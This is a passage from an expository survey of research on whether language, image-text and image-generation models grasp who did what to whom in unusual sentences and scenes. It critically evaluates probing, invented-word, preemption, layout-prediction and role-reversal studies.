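The association learner uses the first shortcut, and the lookup learner can answer only for sentences it has stored. The similarity-based learner's answer depends on what it compares. If it compares whole sentences, it can use "the nurse treats the doctor" to get "the patient treats the doctor" right. If it compares only which nouns tend to do the treating, it wrongly picks the doctor. The rule learner gets all four right as long as it has a rule for passives. The noisy rule learner makes some errors, but it makes no more when the roles are unlikely than when they are likely.

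In a sentence like "the onion chopped the chef", word associations favor the wrong answer about who did what to whom, so a model that relies on them should do worse than chance. In a sentence like "the lawyer saved the author", either person could plausibly have saved the other, so associations are little help and such a model should perform near chance.

### Subjects and objects inside BERT and GPT-2

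*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) used sentences of the first kind. The researchers ran text from a grammatically annotated collection through BERT and GPT-2 and recorded the internal activity at nouns that were the subject or object of a verb. Both models process text in layers, each adding more information from the context. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 examples of each.

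Many nouns usually have the same role in a sentence. For example, chefs chop and onions get chopped, so a probe can do well on ordinary sentences from the words alone. The researchers therefore also trained a probe on the nouns' representations before the model had added any context. They looked separately at nouns whose actual role was the opposite of what this probe predicted.

For typical nouns, probe accuracy was high from the earliest layers. For atypical nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the probes could identify its actual role only in later layers. An average over all nouns would have hidden this difference because typical nouns are much more common.

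In a second experiment, a program swapped the subject and object of real sentences, so word associations alone could not distinguish the two versions. The probes on the higher layers classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy, even though some swapped sentences were as odd as "A hand raises her girl".

The probes might have been relying on a noun's rough position, since English subjects tend to come early. To check, the researchers trained and tested probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. Nouns stayed near their original positions, but accuracy on the atypical nouns fell to about chance.

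These experiments are good evidence that exact word order affects how both models represent a noun. But the probes separated subjects from objects, and the subject of a passive sentence is not the agent. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds.

### Who saved whom

Denning and colleagues tested agents directly, using BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). Their first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". The two most important variations were:

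- "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles and changes the structure
- "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the structure and swaps the roles

For each sentence, they recorded the model's activity at a single position that can carry information about the whole sentence. This was a special summary marker in BERT and the final full stop in the other models. They then measured the similarity between sentences as the cosine between these activity patterns.

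In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the one with swapped roles than to the passive with the same meaning. This pattern was least consistent in Llama 2, where it was estimated to hold for 77–91% of such sentences. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs instead judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than roles do. However, a learner that ignored word order would also rank the swapped sentence as closer to the original than the passive, because the swapped sentence has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The result suggests that roles have little effect on these representations, but it is weaker evidence that syntax has a larger one.

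Roles could still be represented somewhere in the activity, so in the second experiment Denning and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether two sentences had the same roles or swapped ones. With only active and passive sentences, it could have succeeded using just the order of the nouns and the presence of "by". They therefore used 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". They trained the classifier on pairs from ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two.

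Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and accuracy for most layers was below 60%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the classifier had to handle. Accuracy would not vary so much if the classifier had detected a general representation of roles.

Attention heads gave better results. An attention head is a component that sets how much each word's representation draws on each of the other words. Denning and colleagues tested only BERT's, because the other three models cannot look ahead in a sentence. Several of BERT's 144 heads did well. The best reached 79% accuracy and stayed between 78% and 80% however much the two sentences differed in structure. In most structures, the verb's representation drew more on the agent than on the other person, whichever of them was the grammatical subject.

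For comparison, about 70% of people rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with swapped roles. This doesn't show that BERT is better than people at this, because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples and nobody had told the participants to pay attention to roles.

The two studies are compatible. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes to identify each noun's role from the noun itself. Denning and colleagues mostly looked at one position per sentence, where information about roles is mixed with everything else the model represents. They got similar results when they averaged over all the words, but averaging also obscures which noun has which role. BERT evidently extracts information about roles, but that information only slightly affects its representation of the whole sentence.

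All these models had been trained only to predict words. Denning and colleagues deliberately left out chatbots with further training on human feedback. They also avoided asking questions like "who is the agent?", because a wrong answer might only mean that the model misunderstood the question. People who rely on chatbots will still want to know how they answer such questions.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) includes an example from a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The test sentence has five people in nested clauses and gives them unlikely roles. A teacher, not the police officer, reads the mailman his rights. Asked who read the mailman his rights, the model named the teacher at one point in its reasoning, but also wrote that the sentence contained no such event. Most people would struggle with clauses nested this deeply, so the example is better evidence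 about nesting than about unlikely roles. A simple active or passive sentence would better test whether a current chatbot relies on the likely roles.

### Carrying a new word into another construction

These role tests used only familiar words. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) used invented words to test how far BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, extend what they learn in one construction to others.

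They distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A speaker may know that whatever can follow the verb "spray" in an active sentence can be its subject in a passive one. For example, people spray paint, so paint can be sprayed. More abstractly, a speaker knows that this holds for verbs in general, including a verb they have never heard in the passive.

The first experiment tested knowledge about particular verbs. It introduced two new nouns, "thax" for the stuff being sprayed or loaded and "gorx" for the place it goes. The researchers trained the models on 12 short sentences, such as "I sprayed the THAX onto the door", changing only the representations of the new words. They then hid the nouns in 78 other structures, including questions like "Which THAX was the GORX sprayed with?", and checked which noun each model gave a higher probability in each gap.

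RoBERTa was right 81% of the time, DistilBERT 83% and BERT 89%, compared with 50% by chance. All three did 5 to 10 percentage points worse when the two nouns came in the opposite order from the training sentences.

The models seem to have done this through similarity-based generalisation. In their representations, "thax" had become similar to words for substances, and "gorx" to words for countable objects. A model that has already learned where "paint" can go in each structure can then put "thax" in the same places. This doesn't require learning how active and passive sentences are related, because the model could have learned separately, from many examples of each, which nouns fit in which position.

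The second experiment removed this option by introducing a verb, "blorked", that resembled no existing verb. The researchers chose six nouns as its subjects and six as its objects, all with no clear bias toward either position. The training sentences were all active, like "The player has always blorked the clock". The models then had to place the nouns in other structures. A model that handles the passive correctly should assign a higher probability to "The clock was blorked by the player" than to "The player was blorked by the clock".

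This table gives the percentage of nouns that were more probable in the correct position. Every column except the first counts only nouns that the model had placed correctly in the training structure.

| Model | Training structure | Other active sentences, agent first ("Has the player blorked the clock?") | Active, agent second ("Which clock has the player blorked?") | Passive, agent first ("Which player was the clock blorked by?") | Passive, agent last ("The clock was blorked by the player") |
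|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.1 | 75.5 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 55.7 |
| RoBERTa | 79.2 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 39.5 |
| DistilBERT | 88.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 39.9 |

The models did well only when the order was agent, verb, object, as in training. On ordinary passives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT scored below chance, as did five further copies of BERT trained from different random starting points (21–44%). They tended to treat the first noun as the agent. In the other two structures, both nouns come before the verb, so the training order doesn't show which one is the agent, and accuracy was near chance.

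One complication is that some English verbs, such as "cost", have no passive. Nobody says "Five dollars are cost by five tickets". The models had never seen "blorked" in a passive, so they might have treated it like "cost", and they did follow linear order when Wilson and colleagues tested "cost" itself. But this can't explain why the models scored about 50% on active sentences with the object first, since verbs like "cost" allow that order ("It was five dollars that five tickets cost").

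Wilson and colleagues didn't test people, but they imagine a video game that lets players blork mushrooms and clocks. New players would presumably understand "the mushroom was just blorked" straight away. That seems right, though players would also know what blorking was, while the models had only a list of nouns.

This experiment can't show how a larger, current model would handle "blorked". Later experiments have tested invented verbs in other constructions. In one, by Misra and Kim, models saw a new verb in only one of two related patterns ("gave the book to her" and "gave her the book") and could predict whether it would also occur in the other. Other researchers have tested a similar ability without further training by putting invented words into prompts for current chatbots.

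### "I drank the bottle" and "the asleep cat"

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, by Claire Bonial and three colleagues, first released in June 2026, tests one ability that extends how words can be used and another that limits it. *Coercion* means reinterpreting a word to fit its context. In "I drank the bottle", for example, "the bottle" refers to its contents. *Preemption* means learning that a phrase is unavailable because people keep using another in its place. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" and "the sleeping cat" but avoid "the asleep cat", although its meaning would be clear.

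Bonial and colleagues tested coercion with invented nouns, using a context sentence to establish each one as a container or a substance. The model then chose between using a container word to mean its contents, as in "sip the glempkit", and using a substance word to mean its container. People chose the container word 96% of the time.

One test of preemption compared adjectives like "asleep" with ordinary ones like "sleeping", and invented adjectives like "asneld" with ones like "blelming". The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, in which people put familiar adjectives like "asleep" before the noun 20% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary ones. With invented adjectives, the figures were 62% for words like "asneld" and 88% for words like "blelming". People thus extended the restriction to words they had never heard, but less strongly.

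A third experiment used invented verbs. English allows "gave her sister the document", but verbs that describe a way of moving something, like "drag", usually don't fit this pattern ("dragged her sister the document"). Each invented verb first appeared in a context that showed whether it meant a transfer or a movement.

The table covers the models that answered by choosing between two sentences. The last four columns are differences in percentage points. For adjectives, they show how much more often the models chose to put the adjective before the noun with ordinary adjectives than with ones like "asleep". For verbs, they show how much more often the models chose the "gave her sister the document" pattern with transfer verbs than with movement verbs. A positive number means the restriction had an effect.

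| | Container word for contents (%) | Familiar adjectives | Invented adjectives | Familiar verbs | Invented verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 58 | 26 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 72.5 | −10 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 55 | 5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55 | 35 | −12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

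Bonial and colleagues conclude that models coerce, and that larger ones do it better. Qwen3-32B's score of 85% supports this, although it was based on the probabilities of the sentences rather than the model's choices. But four of the seven models scored between 49% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The conclusion therefore fits the best models, while the smaller ones showed little sign of the ability with invented words.

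They also conclude that models don't extend preemption to new words. For adjectives, their figures support this. GPT-5.4, the largest OpenAI model in the study, put familiar adjectives like "asleep" before the noun about as rarely as people did (22.5% of the time), but with invented adjectives its preference was slightly reversed. With only 20 invented adjectives of each kind, the reversal could be due to chance, but the human pattern was clearly missing. The models could still tell which adjectives were like "asleep". When asked to sort the invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones, GPT-5.4 got 39 of 40 right. When the researchers stated the rule in the prompt, the models applied it perfectly.

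The conclusion is too broad for verbs. GPT-5.4 kept more than half of its preference when the verbs were invented (12.5 of 22.5 points), and GPT-4o-mini kept three-quarters. The other models kept little or had no preference to begin with. The revised version of the study acknowledges the two exceptions and suggests that this restriction is easier to extend because it follows the verb's meaning, while the restriction on "asleep" is largely an accident of history. On that view, the verbs show partial blocking instead of full preemption. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits the finding to arbitrary restrictions.

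A model can be good at extending patterns but bad at recognizing their limits, because the two abilities depend on different evidence. Text is full of examples that support "sip the glempkit", because people sip liquids and container words often stand for their contents. Text has no such examples of a restriction. "The asleep cat" is missing from most text, but so are countless phrases that nobody has had a reason to write, and the learner has to work out which absences matter. This is fairly easy for "asleep", which is common but hardly ever comes before a noun. "Asneld" is an invented word that doesn't appear in the training text, so the model has to infer the restriction from other words of its kind. A formula can extract some information from absence, as Zhao's did for determiners and nouns, but training on word prediction doesn't directly reward a model for doing so.

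For the central question, the familiar words are therefore weak evidence, since a lookup learner would avoid "the asleep cat" just as well.

### Whether models learn from the competing phrase

Avoiding a phrase doesn't prove preemption either, even with familiar words. Psychologists have a rival explanation, entrenchment, which holds that hearing a verb often in any construction makes people reluctant to use it in a new one. In preemption, the reluctance comes especially from hearing a competing phrase with the same meaning. Two 2026 studies tried to separate these explanations in language models and reached opposite conclusions.

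Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, found patterns that look like preemption in 14 models. They compared pairs such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books", and measured

ΔS = S(unusual form) − S(usual form)

where S is the average of −log₂ P per word, so less probable sentences score higher. For verbs that strongly favour one form, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a ΔS of 2.41 bits per word, which makes each word of the unusual form about five times less probable on average. For verbs that use both forms freely, it was 0.33.

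The differences between verbs correlated with human preferences at 0.79. Within the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data, the correlation rose from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.78 in the largest. Guo and colleagues then found that ΔS was 2.36 for verbs with one clear competing form and 0.91 for equally frequent verbs with none. If entrenchment were the whole explanation, the two values should have been about equal.

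They also trained GPT-2 further on sentences in which the usual form of ten verbs was three times as frequent, and ΔS rose by 0.73 bits. Tripling the unusual form lowered ΔS by only 0.29 bits. They take this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that it could also arise because the original training text already favoured the usual form.

In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) object to the measure. ΔS is a difference, so it can rise just because the usual form becomes more probable. Suppose the usual form scores 3 bits per word and the unusual one 5. After more training on the usual form, the scores might be 2.2 and 4.9. ΔS would rise from 2 to 2.7, which looks like stronger preemption, even though the unusual form has become slightly more probable.

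Wang, Shi and Misra therefore measured only the unusual form. Children sometimes say things like "Tommy laughed me", and the preemption account holds that they stop because adults say "Tommy made me laugh". The researchers trained small models from scratch on about 26 million words of conversation between children and adults. For each of six verbs, they removed sentences like "made me laugh" from the training text of one set of models, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from the training text of another set. If preemption affected the models, those trained without the competing phrase should have assigned "Tommy laughed me" a higher probability than the others did.

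For most of the verbs, the opposite happened. Removing "made me laugh" made "Tommy laughed me" less probable. Wang, Shi and Misra suggest that the models treat the two constructions as similar, because many verbs occur in both ("she boiled the water", "she got the water to boil"). If so, training on "laugh" in one construction would make it more probable in the other. Consistent with this, training on a batch of text that contained one of these phrases generally moved the probabilities of both constructions in the same direction. They found a weak effect in the direction preemption predicts only when they removed the competing construction for all verbs at once.

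This undermines Guo and colleagues' training experiment more than their comparisons between verbs. People's preferences between two forms are also relative, so the correlation with human judgements is still valid. But a correlation can't show that the models learned from the competing phrase.

The second study is also limited because its models were small, it tested only one construction, and for some verbs there was little to remove. "Smile" occurred only 15 times in the competing construction, compared with 99 for "laugh" and 1,295 for "go". Still, the result fits the failure with invented adjectives. In both cases, models readily used similarity to extend a pattern but had much more trouble learning from the fact that people consistently say something else.

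## A worked case: predicting scene layouts from unusual captions

In the tests so far, models chose between words or sentences, or researchers looked for roles in the models' internal activity. A system can also be asked to lay out the scene that a sentence describes. In *Explicitly Representing Syntax Improves Sentence-to-layout Prediction of Unexpected Situations*, Nuyts, Cartuyvels and Moens (2024) trained systems on ordinary captions, such as "a dog catches a frisbee", and then tested them on captions with one object replaced, as in "a dog catches an oven". The systems did considerably worse on the altered captions. The researchers concluded that language models without explicit syntax exploit co-occurrences in the training data instead of using sentence structure. The study has unusually many controls, and the results of some suggest other explanations.

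### From a caption to a layout

A layout is a set of labelled boxes. The layout for "a dog catches a frisbee" might have a large box labelled "dog" and a small one labelled "frisbee" beside the dog's head. The labels come from the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object.

The system's text encoder, a language model, turns the caption into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A layout predictor with 10 million parameters then turns these vectors into boxes. Nuyts and colleagues trained only the predictor, using 113,000 photographs. They got the best results from a predictor that first estimates the number of objects and then produces all the boxes at once, so they used it for their main comparisons.

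The ordinary test set consists of COCO photographs held back from training. Making the unusual set, called USCOCO, took three steps:

- Annotators linked phrases in the captions to boxes in the photographs.
- A program replaced one linked phrase with a random category from a different group. A frisbee could become an oven, for example, but not a skateboard. The program also proposed four layouts with different sizes or positions for the new box.
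- Three other annotators checked each caption's grammar and chose the layout that fitted best. An item stayed in the set only if at least two chose the same layout and nobody found the caption ungrammatical.

Of 5,413 candidates, 2,441 passed. To check that the combinations were unusual, the researchers counted how often each pair of categories appeared together in an image and compared these counts with those from the training set. The cosine similarity was 99% for the ordinary test set and 47% for USCOCO.

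The set as a whole therefore differs greatly from the training data, though an individual item may still contain a pair that occurred in training. The 47% also reflects how common the individual objects are. A random replacement is as likely to be a toaster as a person, while COCO's photographs contain far more people than toasters. USCOCO thus has rarer objects and rarer pairs, the same confound that affected COGS.

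### Encoders with and without parse trees

The plain encoders receive only the words of the caption. The main one is a small GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, trained on about 40 million tokens of newspaper text. Nuyts and colleagues also tested OpenAI's original GPT-2 in two sizes and two LLaMA models with 7 and 33 billion parameters. For a baseline without access to sentence structure, they shuffled the words of every caption before passing it to the small GPT-2. This encoder had learned from text in normal order, but its layout predictor learned only from shuffled captions.

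The other encoders also receive a parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases. A separate parser writes the tree as brackets and tags, where NP marks a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase:

(NP a dog) (VP catches (NP a frisbee))

The best of these encoders was Transformer Grammars, which limits what each token can attend to so that the model has to compose a phrase's representation from those of its parts. It had the same number of parameters as the small GPT-2 and was trained on the same newspaper sentences, so the two are fairly well matched, but the brackets and tags lengthen the average caption from 11 tokens to 38.

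The researchers also added a term to the predictor's training objective, which they call a structural loss. Each position in the parse tree gets a vector that encodes the path to it from the top of the tree but doesn't include the words. The predictor, meanwhile, produces a vector for each object before choosing its label and box. The structural loss is low if a caption's object vectors V match the vectors E of its own tree better than those of other captions' trees:

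L = −log P(E | V) − log P(V | E)

During training, P(E | V) is the probability of picking the right tree from the batch of captions, given the objects, and P(V | E) is the probability of picking the right objects, given the tree. With 64 captions in a batch, random matching would make each probability 1/64. To do better, the predictor has to keep information about the tree in its object vectors. The loss can also train a predictor whose encoder receives no tree, because the parser can supply one that is used only to compute the loss.

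### The scores

The study uses three scores, all based on F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted objects that are correct) with recall (the share of correct objects that the system predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct layout contains a dog and an oven, and the system predicts a dog, an oven and a person, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. *Label F1* is the F1 score for the labels, ignoring where the boxes are.

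*Overlap F1* counts an object only if the area its box shares with the correct box is also at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A box of exactly the right size still counts if it is shifted sideways by up to a third of its width.

*Distance-weighted F1* looks at pairs of objects. A pair gets credit only if both labels are correct, and the amount is

S = 1 − |d − d′| / √2

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two objects in the correct layout, and d′ is the distance in the predicted one. The layout is a square with sides of length 1, so no distance can exceed √2.

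The table gives each score on the ordinary set, followed by the score on USCOCO. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Encoder | Label F1 | Overlap F1 | Distance-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, shuffled words | 0.656 → 0.566 | 0.286 → 0.166 | 0.349 → 0.213 |
| Small GPT-2 | 0.670 → 0.576 | 0.296 → 0.180 | 0.375 → 0.229 |
| Large GPT-2 | 0.702 → 0.610 | 0.308 → 0.188 | 0.414 → 0.283 |
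| LLaMA, 33 billion parameters | 0.699 → 0.577 | 0.305 → 0.181 | 0.406 → 0.225 |
| Transformer Grammars (trees) | 0.690 → 0.600 | 0.306 → 0.185 | 0.398 → 0.255 |
| Transformer Grammars with structural loss | 0.685 → 0.641 | 0.305 → 0.192 | 0.379 → 0.318 |

With both trees and the structural loss, label F1 fell by 0.044, less than half the small GPT-2's drop. With trees but no loss, it fell by 0.090. With the loss but no trees in the input, the small GPT-2 scored 0.574 on USCOCO, about the same as without the loss.

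Nuyts and colleagues infer that the plain encoders' success on ordinary captions comes from familiar patterns. As further evidence, they note that the small GPT-2 did only slightly worse when the words in the captions were shuffled. In their view, unexpected situations require the compositional structure that explicit syntax provides.

A larger encoder was not a reliable substitute. The small tree model with the loss scored higher on USCOCO than the large GPT-2, which had six times as many parameters and had learned from far more text. LLaMA did no better than the small GPT-2. The researchers suggest this may be because the layout predictor compressed the encoder's vectors to 256 numbers, down from 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Widening the predictor didn't help, perhaps because the much larger predictor overfitted the training set.

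### Whether the captions require syntax

Label F1 fell by 0.094 with the words in order and by 0.090 with the words shuffled. If the ordered system had used word order to handle unusual captions, its score should have fallen less than the shuffled system's. Either it made little use of word order, as the researchers believe, or using word order did not improve label F1.

For label F1, the second explanation is hard to dismiss. A program needs only the words "dog" and "oven" to list the objects in "a dog catches an oven". If it looked up each noun in the list of 80 categories, it would give the same answer for any word order, and it would do as well with an oven as with a frisbee.

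The drop shows that the layout predictor doesn't work like this program. It may leave out the oven or add a person because it has learned that dogs often appear with frisbees and people. That would be reliance on co-occurrence, so this part of the researchers' conclusion is plausible. But a system could avoid the mistake by treating each noun separately, which doesn't require syntax. The predictor may also just be worse at recognising references to rare objects.

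The trees did help with the replaced objects. Nuyts and colleagues found that the structural loss increased recall on these objects alone for the encoders with trees, and sharply decreased it for the small GPT-2 models without them. Perhaps the tags help the predictor identify how many things a caption names and which words name them. That would use grammatical information, but it wouldn't require representing that the dog does the catching.

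### Scores that take position into account

Word order should matter more for where the objects go. "A dog on an oven" and "an oven on a dog" name the same objects but need different layouts. Overlap F1 would usually be lower for a system that swapped the two boxes.

The overlap score dropped by 0.116 for the small GPT-2, 0.120 with shuffled words and 0.113 with trees and the loss, so the combination of trees and the loss barely reduced the gap. That combination scored somewhat higher on USCOCO than the small GPT-2 (0.192 against 0.180), but the small GPT-2 also reached 0.192 with the loss and no trees in its input. The large GPT-2 with the loss had the highest overlap score in the study, 0.205.

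The researchers have a good reply, which is that overlap F1 is a poor measure of layout quality. Many layouts can fit a caption, but a layout scores well only if it is close to a single reference. The problem is worse for USCOCO, where a program placed the replaced object and annotators could only choose among its four proposals. A system that put the oven somewhere equally sensible would get no credit.

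To check the scores against human judgement, the researchers showed three people each pair of predicted layouts for 500 USCOCO captions. People tended to prefer the layouts from trees with the loss to those from the small GPT-2. Their choices agreed with overlap F1 in 15.2% of cases, compared with 41.7% for label F1 and 42.5% for distance-weighted F1.

These percentages need careful interpretation because the scores often rated two layouts equally, while the judges couldn't declare a tie. Overlap F1 is strict enough to give many pairs of layouts the same low score, so it may often tie the two layouts rather than favour the wrong one. In that case, an average over 2,441 captions can still be informative. But the low agreement is a good reason not to rely on overlap F1 alone.

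Distance-weighted F1 is the strongest evidence for the trees. It fell by 0.146 for the small GPT-2 and by only 0.061 for trees with the loss. However, the formula uses only the distance between two objects, not their direction, so a system that swaps the positions of a dog and an oven gets the same score. It also gives generous credit for any pair with the right labels. If the correct distance is 0.5 and the predicted one is 0.2, S is still 0.79. Much of the improvement on this score may therefore come from better labels.

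The human preferences leave the same doubt. People were told to consider whether all the objects were present, whether their arrangement fitted the caption, whether their proportions were reasonable, and whether any additional objects suited the scene. They could therefore have preferred a layout because it included the missing oven, even if its arrangement was no better.

The study gives good evidence that trees and the loss together improve layouts for unusual captions, but much weaker evidence that the plain encoders failed because they used co-occurrence instead of syntax. A role-swap test, with pairs of captions like "a dog on an oven" and "an oven on a dog", would test this more directly.

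### What the trees contributed

Parse trees add tokens and tags as well as information about phrases. To separate these effects, Nuyts and colleagues trained a version of Transformer Grammars on trivial trees, made by moving every closing bracket to the end of the sentence:

(NP a dog (VP catches (NP a frisbee)))

This tree wrongly puts the catching inside the noun phrase "a dog". Without the structural loss, the trivial trees gave a label F1 of 0.571 on USCOCO, no better than the small GPT-2. With the loss, they gave 0.606, which is still almost half of the way from 0.576 to 0.641. For distance-weighted F1, they kept a little more than half of the improvement.

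The half of the improvement that the trivial trees achieved may still come partly from syntax, because these trees keep the tags and opening brackets, which show where each phrase begins. English phrases also tend to extend to the right, and the trivial trees for COCO captions matched the parser's trees fairly well, with an F1 of 0.62. Correct phrase boundaries probably helped too. They raised label F1 by a further 0.035, about twice the typical variation between training runs, with the same kinds of tags and brackets in the input.

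The researchers also trained probes to tell whether a stretch of words formed a phrase. The probes did well on the output of every encoder, including the small GPT-2, so phrase structure was available even without trees. It then faded through the layers of the layout predictor. Nuyts and colleagues suggest that the predictor lost this information because ordinary COCO captions can be handled without it. Shuffled captions produced nearly the same scores on the ordinary set, which supports this explanation.

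With the structural loss, phrase structure remained almost perfectly readable throughout the predictor when the encoder had received trees. For the small GPT-2, it was even more readable in the later layers than in the encoder's output. Yet that system's label F1 on the unusual captions in USCOCO did not improve. The researchers suggest that the information may have been in a form that was harder to use.

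The probes also help identify which part of the system caused a failure. The encoder, which is the language model, supplied information about phrases, but the predictor, a small network that learned from photographs, lost much of it. A failure on USCOCO may therefore reflect how the predictor learned its task rather than how the language model handles sentences.

### Rare pairs or rare objects

Two studies of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether rare pairs cause difficulty or only rare objects do.

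Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, separated the frequency of a pair from that of its members with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that "broom" and "spaniel" each appear in one caption in a thousand. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one caption in a million. PMI is positive if they appear together more often than that and negative if less often.

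Qu and Xie counted words in the 400 million captions used to train a version of CLIP. They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an object for CLIP to identify alongside something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest CLIP model they tested (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

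The generator might have drawn unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also tested real photographs with small pictures of other objects pasted in, where the gap was 10 points. Further training on such photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but changed it little on the fully generated pictures. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects without getting better at unusual pairs in general.

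The effect also appeared in LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. On questions that needed more than yes or no, its accuracy was 15 points lower for word pairs with very low PMI. When the correct answer was yes, LLaVA was also more likely to answer yes if the words in the question often occurred together.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found much less difficulty with new combinations. When given a caption, CLIP models found the matching photograph about as well when the objects had never all appeared together in training as when they had. Matching photographs to captions was slightly worse for new combinations. The frequency of the individual objects predicted success well, and rare objects were the main obstacle.

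Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a photograph of a dog, a ball and a bench as new if the three had never appeared together, even if each pair had. Their photographs show situations that someone came across, while Qu and Xie deliberately included very unlikely pairs. Finding a photograph may also be easier than predicting a layout, because a system can look for each object separately.

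Wiedemer and colleagues' findings suggest that rare objects could cause part of the drop on USCOCO, and Qu and Xie's suggest that rare pairs could add to it. Nuyts and colleagues didn't vary the two separately, so we don't know how much each contributes. Neither CLIP study tested whether a model captures what the objects are doing to each other.

### Scenes with reversed roles

Newer tests do reverse the roles. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) asked image generators for scenes such as a mouse chasing a cat. The generators tended to draw a cat chasing a mouse. To measure this, the researchers used another model to score each image against the requested description and its reverse, then subtracted the first score from the second. A positive result means the image fits the reverse better.

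OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 got −27.7 points for common scenes and +16.0 for the same scenes with the roles swapped. The other four generators showed the same pattern.

Rarity alone may not explain the failure. Malakouti and Kovashka report that generators can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also an unusual scene. They argue that generators struggle with a mouse chasing a cat because pictures of cats chasing mice are abundant. This fits the association learner well, since a boy chasing a mouse is not a common scene that could replace the requested one. However, the researchers didn't count these scenes in the training data, so their claim about frequency is an inference.

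They also trained one generator, SDXL, on related scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. Its bias on reversed scenes fell from 23.1 to 7.9 points, mostly because its images matched the common scene less. That match score fell from 79.7 to 65.8, while the score for the requested scene rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. People preferred the newly trained generator's images to the original's in 69% of comparisons, so the automatic score may understate the improvement.

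Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, reversed the task. They showed models 400 generated images of events like a rabbit chasing a tiger and asked them to choose between the correct description and one with the roles exchanged. The results were:

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| Four proprietary models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 81–89% |
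| Six open models that reason before answering | 55–68% |
| Eight open models that answer immediately | 33–48% |

Most models in the last group did clearly worse than chance, although Ling and colleagues describe the group as performing at chance. With 400 questions, random guessing would rarely give a score below 45%, and seven of the eight models scored 42% or less. These seven must have tended to choose the ordinary description, as a model that relies on word associations would.

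Some of these models had evidently extracted more from the image than their answers showed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose correctly only 38% of the time. When the researchers gave its descriptions of the images to a stronger model, that model chose correctly 76% of the time. Prompting Qwen3-VL to reason before answering raised its own accuracy to 64%. Reasoning also caused a new kind of error, in which models rejected what an image showed because it seemed impossible.

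The main weakness of this test is that it contains only reversed scenes. A model that always picked the stranger description would score 100%, and the generalisation gap can't be calculated without matching ordinary scenes. One of the proposed remedies, further training on 60% of the items, raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 43% to 58% on the rest. But the stranger description was correct in every training example, so the model may have learned to pick it without getting better at identifying who was doing what.

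The proprietary models' results are still strong evidence that these models aren't simple association learners, which would have scored far below 50%. The results don't show how the models succeeded, and an error could come from misreading either the image or the descriptions. CLIP, by contrast, gave the correct and reversed descriptions the same score on average (0.295), so it identified the participants without distinguishing their roles.

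### Models with sentence structure built in

Nuyts and colleagues' more general proposal, that explicit structure helps a model generalise, can also be tested without pictures. Researchers are still developing ways to add parse trees to pre-trained models, as in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026), and still ask how much the trees help if a model already captures syntax from text.

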